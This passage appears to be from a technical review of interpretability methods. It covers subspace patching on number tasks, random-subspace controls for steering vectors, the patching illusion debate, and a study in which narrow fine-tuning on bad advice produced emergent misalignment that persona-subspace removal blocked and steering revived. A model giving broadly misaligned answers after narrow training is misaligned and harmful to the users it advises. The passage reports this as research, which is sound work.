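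The hidden part does affect the output, but one token later than that test measured. A model writes a two-digit number one digit at a time, so the researchers also looked at the second digit. They took the digit-aligned part from a run with one result, such as 52, and the hidden part from a run with another result that has the same first digit, such as 57. The model wrote 57 in 69.2% of cases and 52 in 3.7%. When both parts came from the run with 52, it wrote 52 in 79.9% of cases. A patch that seems to do nothing may therefore have an effect that the experiment didn't measure.

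The control for this last test took the hidden part from an unrelated number, and the model wrote 57 in 8.9% of cases. This shows that the effect depends on which number is patched in. It doesn't show whether 13 other directions would work as well. Testing that would require a comparison with random subspaces.

For this reason, Juan and colleagues are cautious about claiming that a subspace is unique. They repeated the work in a second model, Ministral-3-14B, with 32-dimensional subspaces, and patching produced the donor's answer in only 30 to 40% of cases. They say these subspaces give moderate control over the answer, but don't claim that they are the unique or complete location of the number. In that model, the hidden part identified unseen numbers 93.4% of the time, while random subspaces of the same size averaged 72.3%. None of 200 random subspaces did as well as the hidden part, so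 it is unusually informative about the number, but that information is also spread widely outside it.

### Random vectors inside the right subspace

A direction could have a strong effect just because the output is sensitive to the part of the space it lies in. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* tests this explanation. The models had to classify behaviour in a given context as taboo, normal or expected by answering A, B or C. The researchers computed the gradients of the differences between the letters' scores, which point in the directions that increase those differences fastest. They applied an SVD to the gradients and kept 4 to 16 directions, depending on the model.

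They split their steering vector into the parts inside and outside this subspace. For comparison, they drew ten covariance-matched random vectors, split them the same way, and scaled each part to the length of the matching real part. The table shows the average change in the gap between the probabilities of the two letters the vector was built to separate. It also shows the overall shift in the answer probabilities, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if nothing changes.

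| Vector added | Change in the gap, in points | Overall shift |
|---|---|---|
| Full steering vector | 21.5 | 0.110 |
| Its part inside the subspace | 20.7 | 0.103 |
| Random vectors inside the subspace | 0.9 | 0.091 |
| Its part outside the subspace | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Random vectors outside the subspace | −0.2 | 0.002 |

Random vectors inside the subspace change the answers almost as much overall as the real part does, but on average they don't favour the intended letter. The paper concludes that the vector's direction within the subspace matters, not just whether it lies there.

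That conclusion is right, but the contrast between 20.7 and 0.9 exaggerates how unusual the real vector is. As with random signs, the effects of opposite draws roughly cancel, so the average can be near zero even when individual draws have strong effects. In a four-dimensional subspace, as in Llama, a random direction will often have a cosine of 0.5 or more with the real one or its reverse. The ten individual effects would show how often a random vector does as well as the real one.

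### Removing a persona during and after training

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad advice can make it behave badly on unrelated questions too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Nadaf tested whether the persona subspace described earlier, extracted from Qwen2.5-14B before any such training, is involved. The tests combine removal with steering:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers with the persona subspace | With the random control |
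|---|---|---|
| Removal throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% falls to 0.0% | 27.7% falls to 27.5% |
| Removal only when the fine-tuned model generates text | Falls by 36.0% of its value | Rises by 1.6% of its value |
| Steering the original model at increasing strength | Rises from 0.0% to 45.4% | Stays at about zero |

The three rows cover tests of different things. Removal during fine-tuning tests whether the bad behaviour can develop without the subspace. Removal at generation tests whether the trained model relies on the subspace, and it does so only partly (95% interval 17 to 52%). Steering shows that pushing activations along the subspace affects later layers, but such a push may not occur in normal use.

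Nadaf acknowledges that the random subspace used for removal matched the persona subspace in dimension but not in the share of the activations it removed. Eight random directions, as many as in the shared persona core, hold only about 0.16% of an activation's squared length, so the 27.5% is almost uninformative. The random controls also used a single draw, which can't produce a p-value below 0.5. More draws of the same kind wouldn't help much, but it would help to draw random subspaces that remove the same share of squared length as the persona subspace.

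Removal during fine-tuning also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score on that narrow task fell from 0.902 to zero. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the removal may have prevented the model from learning to play any reckless character, instead of preventing narrow training from spreading. Nadaf notes that the two scores come from the same alignment ratings, so the fall to zero isn't independent evidence for either explanation.

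A further experiment shows why removals are worth checking. Nadaf edited the weights of the fine-tuned model to stop them writing to the persona subspace, but steering still brought back the bad behaviour at the same strength as before. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of the result lay inside the subspace the edit was meant to clear.

### The patching illusion

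*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) also showed that patching a direction can change the output as if it had changed a concept, even when the model doesn't normally use that direction for the concept.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 in every normal run, but changing it would affect later layers. Copying the whole activation from a run with the concept, (1, 0), into a run without it, (−1, 0), changes only the first coordinate, so the output stays the same.

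Now patch only along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The two activations have projections of 1/√2 and −1/√2 onto v. These differ by √2, so the patched activation is

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The second coordinate has gone from 0 to 1, and the output changes as if the concept had appeared. The diagonal direction correlates with the concept because of the first coordinate, which the paper calls causally disconnected, and affects the output because of the second, which the paper calls dormant. Patching either coordinate alone would not change the output, because no later layer uses the first and the second is 0 whether or not the concept is present.

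MLP blocks have many disconnected directions. The matrix that maps a block's neurons back to the residual stream usually goes from 4d dimensions to d, so its null space has at least three quarters as many dimensions as the neuron space. Makelov and colleagues argue that whenever one component passes a feature to another through the residual stream, the MLP layers in between probably contain an illusory direction for that feature.

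They found an example of the illusion in practice with distributed alignment search. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". A single direction in one MLP layer seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that encodes the same information, and further experiments on the mechanism confirmed that the model uses it. They consider patching in the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

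The illusion may also explain other researchers' finding that a small change to one layer's weights can alter a fact in a language model even if the fact doesn't seem to be stored in that layer. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to such a weight change, so the change could work by activating a dormant direction.

### The reply and what remains disputed

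In 2024, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including several developers of distributed alignment search, published a reply. They argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the illusions found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces.

The two-coordinate example illustrates the argument about definitions. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the diagonal v becomes the first axis, and we can call the new coordinates neurons 1 and 2. Neuron 1 is 1/√2 and neuron 2 is −1/√2 when the concept is present, and the signs are reversed when it is absent. The output depends on the sum of the two neurons, which is always zero. It now seems natural to say that neuron 1 represents the concept and affects the output, while neuron 2 cancels its effect. Patching neuron 1 alone breaks the cancellation.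 The activations and the patch are the same as before, but the direction no longer looks like an illusion.

Makelov and colleagues had already discussed this interpretation and agree it is mathematically equivalent. They find it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain pairs of subspaces that cancel exactly. Patching the outputs can't settle this, since both descriptions predict the same results. The dispute is partly about what it means for a model to represent a concept, and partly about how often researchers find such directions when they train and test their subspaces carefully. Under either description, though, the two coordinates in the example together don't pass the concept on in a normal run.

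### Why a random subspace doesn't detect the illusion

A random direction in a d-dimensional layer has typical components of 1/√d along both the disconnected and the dormant direction. Patching along it therefore changes the dormant coordinate by about 2/d in the example, compared with 1 for the illusory diagonal direction. With d = 3,072, the diagonal's effect is about 1,500 times that of a typical random direction. It would have a larger effect than any number of random draws, as would a direction the model uses.

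The search looks for directions that change the output when patched, while the random control estimates how often a direction would do so without a search. Beating the control shows that the search found such directions, but it doesn't rule out the illusion, because an illusory direction also changes the output when patched.

Testing on held-out prompts doesn't expose the illusory direction either, because the disconnected coordinate is correlated with the concept on new prompts too. The illusory direction would also outperform directions found by repeating the search with shuffled labels, because shuffling destroys that correlation.

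Other tests can detect it:

- **Patch the whole component.** If this has no effect but patching one direction inside it does, the direction is suspect.
- **Split the direction.** Separate the part that later layers can read from the part they can't, and patch each one alone. A direction the model uses should still work after the unreadable part is gone. In the illusion, neither part works alone.
- **Repeat the search where the concept shouldn't pass through.** Running the same optimisation in layers where a whole-component patch does nothing shows how often it succeeds without the model using the layer.

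The in-context learning subspace shows no sign of the illusion on the first test, since patching the whole activation recovered more of the gap than patching the subspace did. Tang and colleagues also estimated the subspace with an SVD rather than optimising it for the effect of patching. Juan and colleagues did optimise theirs, but they worked in the residual stream. They also split each subspace into a digit-aligned part and a hidden part, which resembles the second test. Patching the digit-aligned part alone gave the donor's first digit with a probability of 94.7%, so this part isn't dormant. The hidden part has little immediate effect but changes the next digit, so it isn't disconnected.
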